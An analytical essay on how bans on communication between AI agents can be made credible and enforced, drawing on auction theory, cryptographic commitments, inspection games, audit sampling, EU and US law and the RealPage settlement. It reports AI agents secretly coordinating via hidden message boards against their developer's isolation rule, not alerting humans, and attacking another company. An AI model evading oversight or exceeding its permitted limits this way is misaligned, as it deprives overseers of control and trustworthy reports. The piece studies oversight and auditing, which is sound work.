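With a continuous range of costs and values, an ascending auction can be both credible and as profitable as the best possible auction, but no sealed-bid auction can. Alternatively, the seller can announce the minimum price publicly, so that she can't tell the two bidders different things.

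Although Banchio and colleagues write only about auctions, OpenAI's isolation rule seems to have the same weakness. It allows communication in some fraction of samples, and outsiders don't know which ones. A developer with such a rule could respond to any message an auditor found by saying that communication was allowed in that run. (OpenAI did not do this in July; it described the messages as unauthorized.)

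The equivalent of a public minimum price would be a list of the permitted runs, fixed before any of them start. The developer could keep the list private and publish only its hash. When an auditor found a message, the developer would have to reveal the list and show that the run was on it. A developer could still list every run, so the auditor should also limit how many the list can contain.

### Proving something about a hidden rule

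A developer may want to keep its communication rules secret, for example because disclosing them would help competitors or attackers. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows that someone can commit to a rule and prove that it has certain properties and that an outcome follows from it, without revealing the rule.

The traditional solution is to tell the rule to a neutral third party. Goethe tried this when he sold a manuscript. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

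Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with mathematics. In their simplest example, a seller commits to a price that the buyer will learn only if they trade. Everyone uses the same very large prime number q and two public numbers, g and h, drawn at random from a suitable set. The seller writes the price in binary, so that $60 becomes 111100. For each digit, she picks a secret random number r and sends the buyer

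C = gʳ mod q if the digit is 0, or C = hʳ mod q if the digit is 1,

where "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. Every number she could send is both a power of g and a power of h, so C doesn't tell the buyer which one she used. To change a digit later, she would need to know both powers. She could then calculate the power that turns g into h, which is a problem that nobody is known to be able to solve for primes of this size.

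The buyer now says how much he would pay. If he says $50 and the seller's price is higher, she sends him a zero-knowledge proof of that, which reveals nothing else about her price. For more complicated rules, she can prove in advance that they have a particular property, such as making honest bidding each buyer's best strategy.

The guarantee depends on these problems being hard to solve and on each person trusting their own software, as people already do when they shop online. The simple examples need little enough computing power to run on a smartwatch.

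A developer could use this to prove that a secret list of permitted connections contains none between two customers' agents. That proof would be useful, but it would cover only the list. In an auction, the outcome is a winner and a price, and the buyer sees what he is asked to pay. An outsider, however, doesn't see every connection that a developer's machines make, so she can't check that the machines follow the list.

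Canetti and colleagues also note that many possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs are difficult because it is unclear exactly what to prove. "The list allows no connection between these agents" is clear enough, but "no information passed between these agents" is much harder to turn into a statement that anyone could prove about a real data center.

### How many people have to compare notes

Akbarpour and Li define a safe deviation by what one bidder can see, but bidders can sometimes talk to each other. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, measure how many of them would have to. A group detects a deviation if the group's results couldn't have come from the announced rule, whatever everyone outside the group reported. For a given set of reports,

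auditability index = the largest, over all deviations, of the size of the smallest group that detects it.

A lower index is better, because fewer people have to share private information to expose a breach. Grigoryan and Möller rate each rule by its worst case over all possible reports. The first-price auction has an index of 2, and the second-price auction has an index of N, the number of bidders.

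Adding a third bidder, who offers $40, shows why the second-price auction does so badly. The auctioneer again charges the winner $95. The winner and the person who bid $60 can't prove that this price is false by comparing their bids, because the third bid could have been $95. All three bidders have to share their bids to show that neither losing bid was $95, so the overcharge can't be proven if one of them refuses.

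The index applies to honest mistakes as well as fraud. In Chicago, an official audit of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions for 2016–17 found that nearly 6,900 did not comply with the rules. Some principals had broken the rules knowingly, but many didn't know all of them, partly because they were scattered across several documents. A developer's staff could also break a communication ban without knowing it.

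For a communication ban, the index depends on how much of the breach customers can see. If a customer finds another agent's message in her own agent's records, she can detect the breach alone. If her agent knows a number that only another customer's agent should have, the two customers have to compare what they know, unless one auditor controls both accounts, as in the planted-secret test. If agents exchange messages inside the company without any visible effect on customers, even all the customers together can't detect it.

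This last situation never arises in an auction, because all the bidders together know every bid and every result and can always expose a deviation. A developer's customers see only a small part of what its machines do, so some breaches have no auditability index at all. Having more customers share records would help detect leaks between their agents, but it wouldn't have revealed the message boards in OpenAI's internal tests.

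### Promises that others can check afterwards

Outsiders may not need to watch a developer all the time if they can check later whether it kept its promise. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments they call ex post verifiable, meaning that an observer can tell from the players' actions whether anyone broke the commitment. They argue that outside enforcement, for example by a court, seems close to impossible without this property.

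Among the promises Sauerberg and Oesterheld study, disarmament is the closest match to a communication ban. It is a promise not to take certain actions. Giving up an action can leave everyone better off, even though each player has fewer options. But finding which actions to give up can be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any disarmament guaranteed to help everyone is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known.

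In the model, the players' actions are visible once the game is over, but a developer's actions may not be. A ban can be verified afterwards only if breaking it would leave a record that someone else holds. "No customer's agent will post to an outside website" meets this condition better than "our agents will not coordinate", because the website's owner can check the site's logs.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also point out that some commitments require outsiders to see how a representative makes decisions, which is harder to achieve. A promise about what agents intend would be one of these, because an agent's written reasoning is only partial evidence of its intentions.

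### Applying the model to a developer

None of these works is about bans on communication between AI agents, so any implications for such bans are inferences. Like the auctioneer, the developer announces a rule and then sees far more than anyone else. Customers and auditors, like the bidders, each see only some of what happens.

Suppose a developer promises that customers' agents can't share information, but secretly lets them use a common store of solved problems to save computing time. A customer notices that her agent finished early, but the task may have been easy. An auditor checks the official messaging tool and finds nothing, as he would if the ban were working. Everything they see has an innocent explanation, so this is a safe deviation, and because it saves money, the ban isn't credible. A heavy penalty wouldn't help unless someone had a chance of detecting the breach.

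One way to make the ban more credible is to remove the benefit of breaking it, much as the first-price auction leaves the auctioneer nothing to gain by lying about the other bids. An evaluator who wants to score agents separately could give each one an unrelated problem, so that another agent's answer is of little use. General techniques could still help, as the methods that spread between DeepMind's agents did, but the developer would gain less by letting its agents talk.

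The developer may also want isolation for its own purposes. A company that needs to measure accurately what one agent can do has little reason to let agents communicate during the test. This makes its public promise to prevent communication fairly credible, though less so if the company also plans to advertise the score.

A third way is to make sure the developer doesn't have the information it might misuse. Schlegel and Sun suggest that software agents could commit to forgetting what they have learned, using protected hardware that deletes it after use. An auctioneer that had forgotten the losing bids couldn't exploit them. Two companies' agents could meet in a protected environment, find out whether a deal is possible, and keep nothing if it isn't. The agents would still communicate, so this would replace a total ban with a narrower promise about what information they keep. It also assumes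 that nobody keeps a hidden copy and that the hardware resists attack.

Reputation gives a developer another reason to keep its word. Akbarpour and Li note that its force depends on how much the auctioneer cares about future business and how often people detect deviations. They think bidders in online advertising could plausibly detect cheating from statistics, because those auctions happen so often. Businesses that use thousands of agents might likewise detect banned communication from unusually similar prices or answers, but someone who relies on a single important test couldn't.

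### Where the comparison breaks down

The model is about the developer's incentives, so it doesn't cover agents that disobey an honest developer. OpenAI had good reason to want isolated agents in its July test, but the agents communicated anyway. Even if the company had made a perfectly credible promise, outsiders would have learned only that it wanted its agents to be isolated.

Incentives may still affect how hard a developer looks for disobedience. Monitoring costs money, and finding a breach can be embarrassing. When a developer reports no breaches, most outsiders can't tell whether it monitored well or poorly, so it can break a promise to watch for them with little risk of being caught. This doesn't show that OpenAI monitored poorly on purpose, and its own security team also suffered from the gaps in monitoring.

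Deployments also lack the fixed outcomes of an auction, where the rules determine the winner and the price from the bids. Agents may work for weeks on tasks with no single correct result. An agent that knows something surprising may have guessed it, read it on a web page or learned it in training. Because so many innocent explanations are available, more deviations are safe than in an auction. A developer can reduce this problem by making a narrower promise, such as that an agent will receive data only through a particular gateway. Data that arrived another way would then have no innocent explanation.

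Akbarpour and Li prove that letting groups of bidders share what they saw never gives the auctioneer new ways to break the rules undetected, and may remove some. Yet real auctioneers often forbid bidders to confer, because bidders who talk can agree to keep prices low. This ban also makes the auctioneer's own cheating harder to detect.

A communication ban has the same drawback when the agents are the observers. Suppose a marketplace promises to show every purchasing agent the same prices, but forbids the agents to talk to one another. It could quote each agent a different price without any of them knowing, and so benefit from the ban it enforces. If the agents could compare quotes, they would soon find out, though they might also use the channel to collude.

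Each agent could report what it saw to an independent auditor, who would compare the reports. The agents' owners could also compare reports, if their contracts allow it. Neither arrangement lets the agents talk to each other directly, but both depend on the agents reporting accurately, and in the OpenAI incident the investigators found no agent that alerted a human. The auditor would also need to reply carefully, because an answer to one agent that depended on another's report would create a channel between them.

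## What would deter a breach, and who can impose the cost?

A developer that could profit from secretly breaking a communication ban will comply only if it expects a breach to cost more than it earns. The expected cost depends on how often someone audits, how often an audit finds a breach, and how large the penalty is. As of December 2026, the European Commission probably has the strongest powers to inspect and fine AI developers. But it doesn't plan to apply its rules to what happens inside a test, where OpenAI's agents first broke their isolation rule.

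### How many transcripts an auditor needs

Suppose that 1% of an AI company's runs contain a forbidden message, and that each run has one transcript. If an auditor reads n transcripts chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains a breach is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This reaches 95% when n is 299. If she recognizes only half of the breaches she reads, each transcript gives her a 0.5% chance of finding one, and she needs 598 transcripts.

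If a reviewer recognizes every breach and finds none in 299 transcripts, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs contain one. In 100,000 runs, almost 1,000 could still contain a breach.

Random sampling would have worked well for detecting the largest breach of July 2026. If OpenAI was running 40,000 agents, the roughly 1,200 on the main message board were 3% of them, and a random sample of 99 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. The agents reasoned openly, so a reviewer reading that transcript would probably have spotted the breach.

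The sample has to come from the runs the claim is about. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every important record in an audit come with a statement of which population it came from, what the auditor left out and why, and whether the recording finished. A transcript cut off at a size limit can be genuine and still lack the part where the agent sent a message.

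### When many agents share one channel

The calculation above treats each transcript as an independent chance to find a breach. But agents that share a channel break the rule together, so transcripts from the same group tend to either all show a breach or all be clean.

Suppose a developer runs its agents in groups of 100, and in 1% of the groups every agent uses a hidden message board. If the auditor draws 299 transcripts at random from all the groups, she still has about a 95% chance of including a breach. If the developer instead hands her 300 transcripts from three groups, she has really checked only three things, and her chance falls to

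1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling for the value of n observations when each pair has correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between transcripts within a group is only 0.1, a hundred transcripts from that group provide about as much information as nine independent ones. An auditor should therefore sample a few transcripts from each of many groups, and select them herself.

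Her mistakes can also be correlated, as in repeated planted-secret tests. If the agents on a board write in a code she can't recognize, she will miss it in every transcript she reads. Adding a different kind of check, such as a search of shared storage, would help her more than reading more transcripts.

### Making a breach unprofitable

Let a be the chance of an audit in a given period, d the chance that an audit detects a breach, F the penalty and G the developer's gain from the breach. If the developer cares only about its expected profit, it has no reason to break the rule when

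a × d × F ≥ G.

If a breach gains the developer 20 million, the penalty is 100 million and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting the breach, audits have to take place at least 40% of the time to deter it. If the developer also has to give back the gain when caught, it loses 120 million, and audits are needed only a third of the time.

If detection falls to 10%, the formula gives an audit rate of 200%, which is impossible. Even with an audit in every period, deterring a breach would take a penalty of at least 200 million. Doubling either the detection rate or the fine halves the number of audits needed. For a communication ban, detection is usually the weak point, and a legislature can raise a fine much more easily than an auditor can double her detection rate.

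False alarms weaken deterrence because a developer that obeys the rule may also have to pay. If an audit wrongly finds a breach with probability f, the condition becomes

a × (d − f) × F ≥ G.

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, audits in the example would have to take place 50% of the time instead of 40%.

### Why an inspector should commit to an audit rate

Game theorists have long studied this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they have an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). Arms control, tax audits and fare evasion are standard applications.

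To see how the game works, suppose that an audit costs the inspector 2 million, and that a breach does 40 million of harm unless an audit catches it in time. The developer's numbers are the same as before. If the inspector always audited, the developer would comply, and she would be tempted to stop wasting money on audits. If she never audited, the developer would break the rule. The only stable outcome is for both of them to be unpredictable:

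- The inspector audits 40% of the time, which makes the developer indifferent between complying and breaking the rule.
- The developer breaks the rule 10% of the time. An audit then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 million of harm on average, which is exactly what it costs, so the inspector is indifferent too.

Her average loss is 4 million per period.

Now suppose she announces that she will audit slightly more than 40% of the time, and can't change her mind. The developer complies. She pays about 0.8 million per period for audits and suffers no breaches, so her loss falls by 80%. The developer is no worse off, because its expected profit from breaking the rule was already zero.

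In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it, and show that this applies naturally to inspections. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) apply the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms, and find that the inspected party still complies under reasonable assumptions.

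The regulator's commitment to audit must also be credible. Once the developer complies, every audit finds no breach, and a regulator with a tight budget will want to skip a few. If the developer expects that, announcing the audits no longer deters it. A law that fixes the number of audits would help, as would a budget that the regulator can spend only on audits. The regulator could also choose which runs to audit by a public lottery, held after the developer has handed over hashes of its logs.

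Deterrence can also fail when inspections run out. In von Stengel's solution of a game with several periods, an inspector who commits to her strategy can induce legal behavior only while inspections remain. A developer that knows the year's last audit is over can breach the ban until January without facing another. An auditor with a fixed number of visits should therefore avoid revealing when she has used them up.

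When an offender breaks a rule openly and irreversibly, the enforcer sees the violation before choosing how to respond. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* suggests that in some such cases the enforcer may do better by staying flexible than by committing to a response in advance. A developer that publicly abandons a safety pledge is in a similar position to these offenders. One that secretly lets its agents communicate is not, because the regulator has to look for the violation before she can respond to it.

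### Breaches that the developer did not choose

So far we have assumed that the developer breaks the rule on purpose. But agents can also break it without the developer's approval. OpenAI's agents communicated in July, apparently against the company's wishes. Agents don't pay fines, so a penalty can prevent this kind of breach only by giving the developer a reason to take more care.

Suppose that better monitoring costs the developer 5 million and lowers the chance that its agents will break the rule from 30% to 10%. With audits 40% of the time, 50% detection and a penalty of 100 million, each breach costs the developer 20 million on average. Monitoring therefore saves it

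(0.3 − 0.1) × 20 = 4 million,

and it won't pay 5 million for that. If audits take place 60% of the time, the saving rises to 6 million and monitoring is worth buying. The audit rate that deters a deliberate breach may therefore be too low to make a developer careful.

Monitoring also creates evidence. If the auditor can read the monitor's alerts, her chance of detecting a breach might rise from 50% to 90%. Even if she audits 60% of the time, monitoring would then save the developer only 3.6 million, so it would prefer not to monitor. This is a serious flaw in a simple fine, because the fine punishes the developers that watch their agents most closely.

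A much smaller penalty for self-reported breaches would fix the problem in this example. If the penalty for a reported breach is 10 million, a developer that monitors and reports everything expects to pay 1 million instead of 9 million. The difference easily covers the cost of monitoring. The regulator would have to keep the full penalty for breaches that the developer found and concealed, and perhaps add a penalty for failing to monitor.

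Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Bonds and safe harbors

A developer could put up the penalty in advance. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a system in which a company that deploys an AI agent posts a bond that it can lose if the agent does harm. In return, the company's liability is capped as long as the agent stays within approved limits. The people the agent affects contribute to one side or the other to decide whether it may keep running. If support falls too low, the agent's license to use computing power isn't renewed, and the chips enforce the decision.

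A bond has two advantages over a fine. The regulator doesn't have to collect the money from a company that may be unable or unwilling to pay, and customers can take a large bond as a sign that the company is confident in its own agents. But a bond doesn't change the chance of detecting a breach. A developer that posts 100 million and expects a 1% chance of losing it faces an expected cost of 1 million.

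Chandra and colleagues limit their design to agents whose harm is reversible and whose results someone can establish decisively. A secret message between two agents often fails the second condition. They also acknowledge that a commercial platform may have no reason to adopt a system that lets outsiders stop its agents, so a regulator might have to require it. The safe harbor could still support a communication ban if a law capped liability for developers that route all their agents' traffic through an attested gateway. An inspector can check for this routing more easily than for secret messages.

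### What the European Commission can reach

The EU's AI Act has no rule about communication between agents, but it requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An isolation rule matters under the Act when a developer relies on it to control such a risk.

The Commission's AI Office can demand information, and a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough or if the Commission's scientific panel issues an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or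 €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, which is large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition in the earlier example.

Access to a model isn't enough to check whether agents are isolated, because an evaluator who questions the model can't see which servers its agents share. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the Commission's draft procedural rules, access could also include the model's weights, internal access, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Infrastructure access would be the most useful power for checking a ban, because an inspector could look for shared storage and undeclared connections.

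These powers took effect only on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first test of the rules. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

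Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but considers them applicable once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

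On this reading, the Act covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using since May. A developer could break an isolation rule for months without violating the Act, as long as nothing got out. The Commission would probably learn about the broken rule only while investigating some other harm. Limiting the Act this way is sensible for a law about products, but it leaves out the breaches that matter to anyone relying on the developer's test scores.

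The Commission has asked questions but has not announced a fine. Virkkunen said enforcement always begins with requests for information and that formal investigations are possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement.

### American law and voluntary promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models, and to follow it. If a developer includes a ban on communication between agents in its framework, breaking the ban can violate state law. If it announces the ban only in a blog post, this duty doesn't apply, although the law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law wouldn't cover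 a ban meant to prevent price collusion in either case.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation. A single fine wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain $20 million from a breach, even if detection were certain, so the state would have to count many separate violations. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it won't apply to a breach in December 2026.

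US consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, including a developer's false public promises if they influence what customers buy. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised isolated agents while letting them communicate, but this rule would not cover a company that had never promised isolation. The agency can usually seek fines only after it has obtained an order and the company has violated it. A first false promise may therefore do the developer little harm beyond damaging its reputation.

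A contract can be much more specific. A customer could require that her agents exchange no data with other customers' agents, reserve a right to audit, name the records that would settle a dispute, and fix the damages in advance. Without fixed damages, she might have to prove how much a leaked message cost her. But courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment instead of an estimate of the loss. A contract also protects only the parties, and a customer of the finished product has no contract covering the developer's internal tests.

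Someone without a contract with the developer can sue in tort, the law of wrongful harm. Hugging Face, for example, could try to recover the cost of an intrusion. The claim would concern the harm and perhaps the developer's carelessness, which the broken isolation rule would help show. Anyone suing over messages between agents that caused no loss would have a weak claim.

The White House accord on AI is voluntary, and so are the laboratories' pledges to admit embedded evaluators. An evaluator inside the company could see internal systems that a customer can't, so the pledges may help detect breaches more than some of the laws do. But the pledges set no penalty for breaking them, and a company can narrow the evaluator's access when the findings become inconvenient. Consumer-protection law might apply if a company advertised such a pledge and then broke it.

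| Source of power | Does it reach a communication ban? | Does it reach internal systems? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | If the ban helps control a serious risk | Yes, but the Commission won't apply the rules to tests without outside effects | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's 2025 law | If the ban is in the developer's published framework | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
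| New York's RAISE Act | Probably on similar terms | Yes, from January 2027 | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US consumer-protection law | If the developer promised it publicly | Only as evidence that the promise was false | Usually an order, then fines for violating it |
| Contract | If the contract includes it | If the contract covers them | Damages, or whatever the parties agreed |
| Tort | Only if the breach leads to harm | As evidence in a lawsuit | Damages |
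| White House accord and evaluator pledges | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses | None of their own |

### The RealPage settlement as a precedent

The closest existing model for an enforceable ban on sharing information through software comes from the US case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data every day and received recommendations based on each other's data. The landlords could influence one another's prices without exchanging messages, much as Anthropic's pricing agents did. RealPage settled in November 2025.

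The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) limits how RealPage may use and share landlords' confidential data. RealPage's software may not use one landlord's data to recommend rents to another, apart from a narrow exception for new properties. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It also may not show landlords each other's data in its pricing software, even in combined or anonymous form, with another narrow exception.

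These terms are a workable substitute for a ban on all information flow. They define which data are protected, where the software may not use them, and how old the data must be before the restriction loosens. An inspector can check each of these against the code and the training records. A ban on communication between agents could similarly specify which customers' files may not reach which agents, though agents, unlike rent software, can invent new channels.

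The judgment also provides for a monitor. The government chooses her, with the court's approval, and RealPage pays her. RealPage can suggest three candidates, but the government doesn't have to choose any of them. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code, and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and whether it uses or shares confidential data. She can hire experts at RealPage's expense. RealPage may not retaliate against employees who talk to her, and it can object to her actions only for malfeasance.

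She serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months, while the judgment lasts seven years. After she leaves, the government can still inspect the code and records, but nobody has to visit regularly. RealPage's general counsel must also certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, which gives at least one senior person a strong reason to ask questions.

If RealPage breaks the terms, the court can hold it in contempt. The government would only have to show that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than contempt cases usually require. If the government wins, RealPage also pays the government's legal costs. The monitor's reports go to the government and are generally confidential, so renters have to rely on officials who have read them to know whether RealPage is complying.

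RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and its federal settlement contained no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). Private lawsuits imposed a larger cost. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved class-action settlements with RealPage and large landlords worth nearly $360 million, almost four years after the first lawsuits. The renters could point to higher rents as a loss, but customers who relied on isolated AI agents may find their losses much harder to show.

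A federal judge approved the government's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government had defended the settlement against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Ten states that had joined the lawsuit were not part of the settlement (Rico, 2025). In September, a group of states told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), so RealPage could still face further terms or penalties.

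### A lighter version for a landlord

In July 2026 the US Department of Justice proposed a different arrangement for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments and used RealPage's software. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would forbid the company to share competitors' confidential data when setting rents. The ban would cover data obtained "through any means, whether directly or through an intermediary", and the examples include text messages, shared documents and online forums. This wording is close to the definition of a channel that a ban on communication between AI agents needs, although it covers only one kind of information and one purpose.

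Each year, Willow Bridge's own compliance officer must audit the employees who set rents and at least 12 randomly selected employees who manage properties. Committing to an audit rate is advisable under inspection theory, but this rate is low, so the audit is better suited to finding widespread violations than a few careful offenders. If 1% of the employees who manage properties were breaking the rule, a random sample of 12 would have an 11% chance of including at least one of them. If 10% were, the chance would be 72%.

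Willow Bridge gets an outside monitor if the court finds a violation, or if it uses another company's pricing software without the required certification, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). The threat of a monitor is a penalty because a monitor would be expensive and intrusive. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way, with light checks at first and a resident inspector after the first proven breach. This would save money, but it would work only if the light checks found that breach.

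Both arrangements rest on antitrust law, so they could be a model for a ban that prevents competitors' agents from coordinating prices. They would not help an evaluator if the agents being tested shared answers. Because both companies agreed to their terms without a trial, neither judgment settles what a court would order an unwilling AI developer to do.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the developer for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself scores 0, a second team inside the company scores 1, and a separate organization that the company pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires someone other than the company to appoint and pay the auditor and give her enforceable rights of access.

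RealPage's monitor is hard to place on this scale. RealPage pays her but can't choose her, and refusing to pay would violate the judgment. She is probably more independent than an auditor who works for free but needs an invitation, because who provides the money matters less than who can cut it off. An AI developer could likewise pay a fee to a regulator, which would choose the auditor and decide whether to keep them.

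The grade also depends on the auditor's tools and evidence. An auditor who uses the same AI model as the developer may miss the same problems, and evidence is weaker if the developer could have altered it. Ghanem and Al-Bander set an audit's overall grade at the lowest of its three grades. By this standard, the outside investigation of OpenAI's July incident would score badly wherever it relied on the AI analysts alone, because those analysts used a model that had taken part in the incident. Many of its findings are still convincing. The grade describes how independent an audit is, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade doesn't make up for a bad design.

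Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind helps little. The formula for clustered transcripts also applies to reviewers, and at a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, so drawing reviewers from different model families does not ensure that their judgments are independent.

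In one model, an ordinary internal audit that combines a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values, such as how often the team reports what it finds, so it isn't an estimate for any real company. But it illustrates how a developer could pay for three layers of checking and still catch few faults if the layers share the same weaknesses.

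An independent auditor also needs enough access to do the job. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These experts would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A court has given RealPage's monitor comparable rights over rent software, backed by the threat of contempt, while METR's investigators had to negotiate with the company they were investigating.
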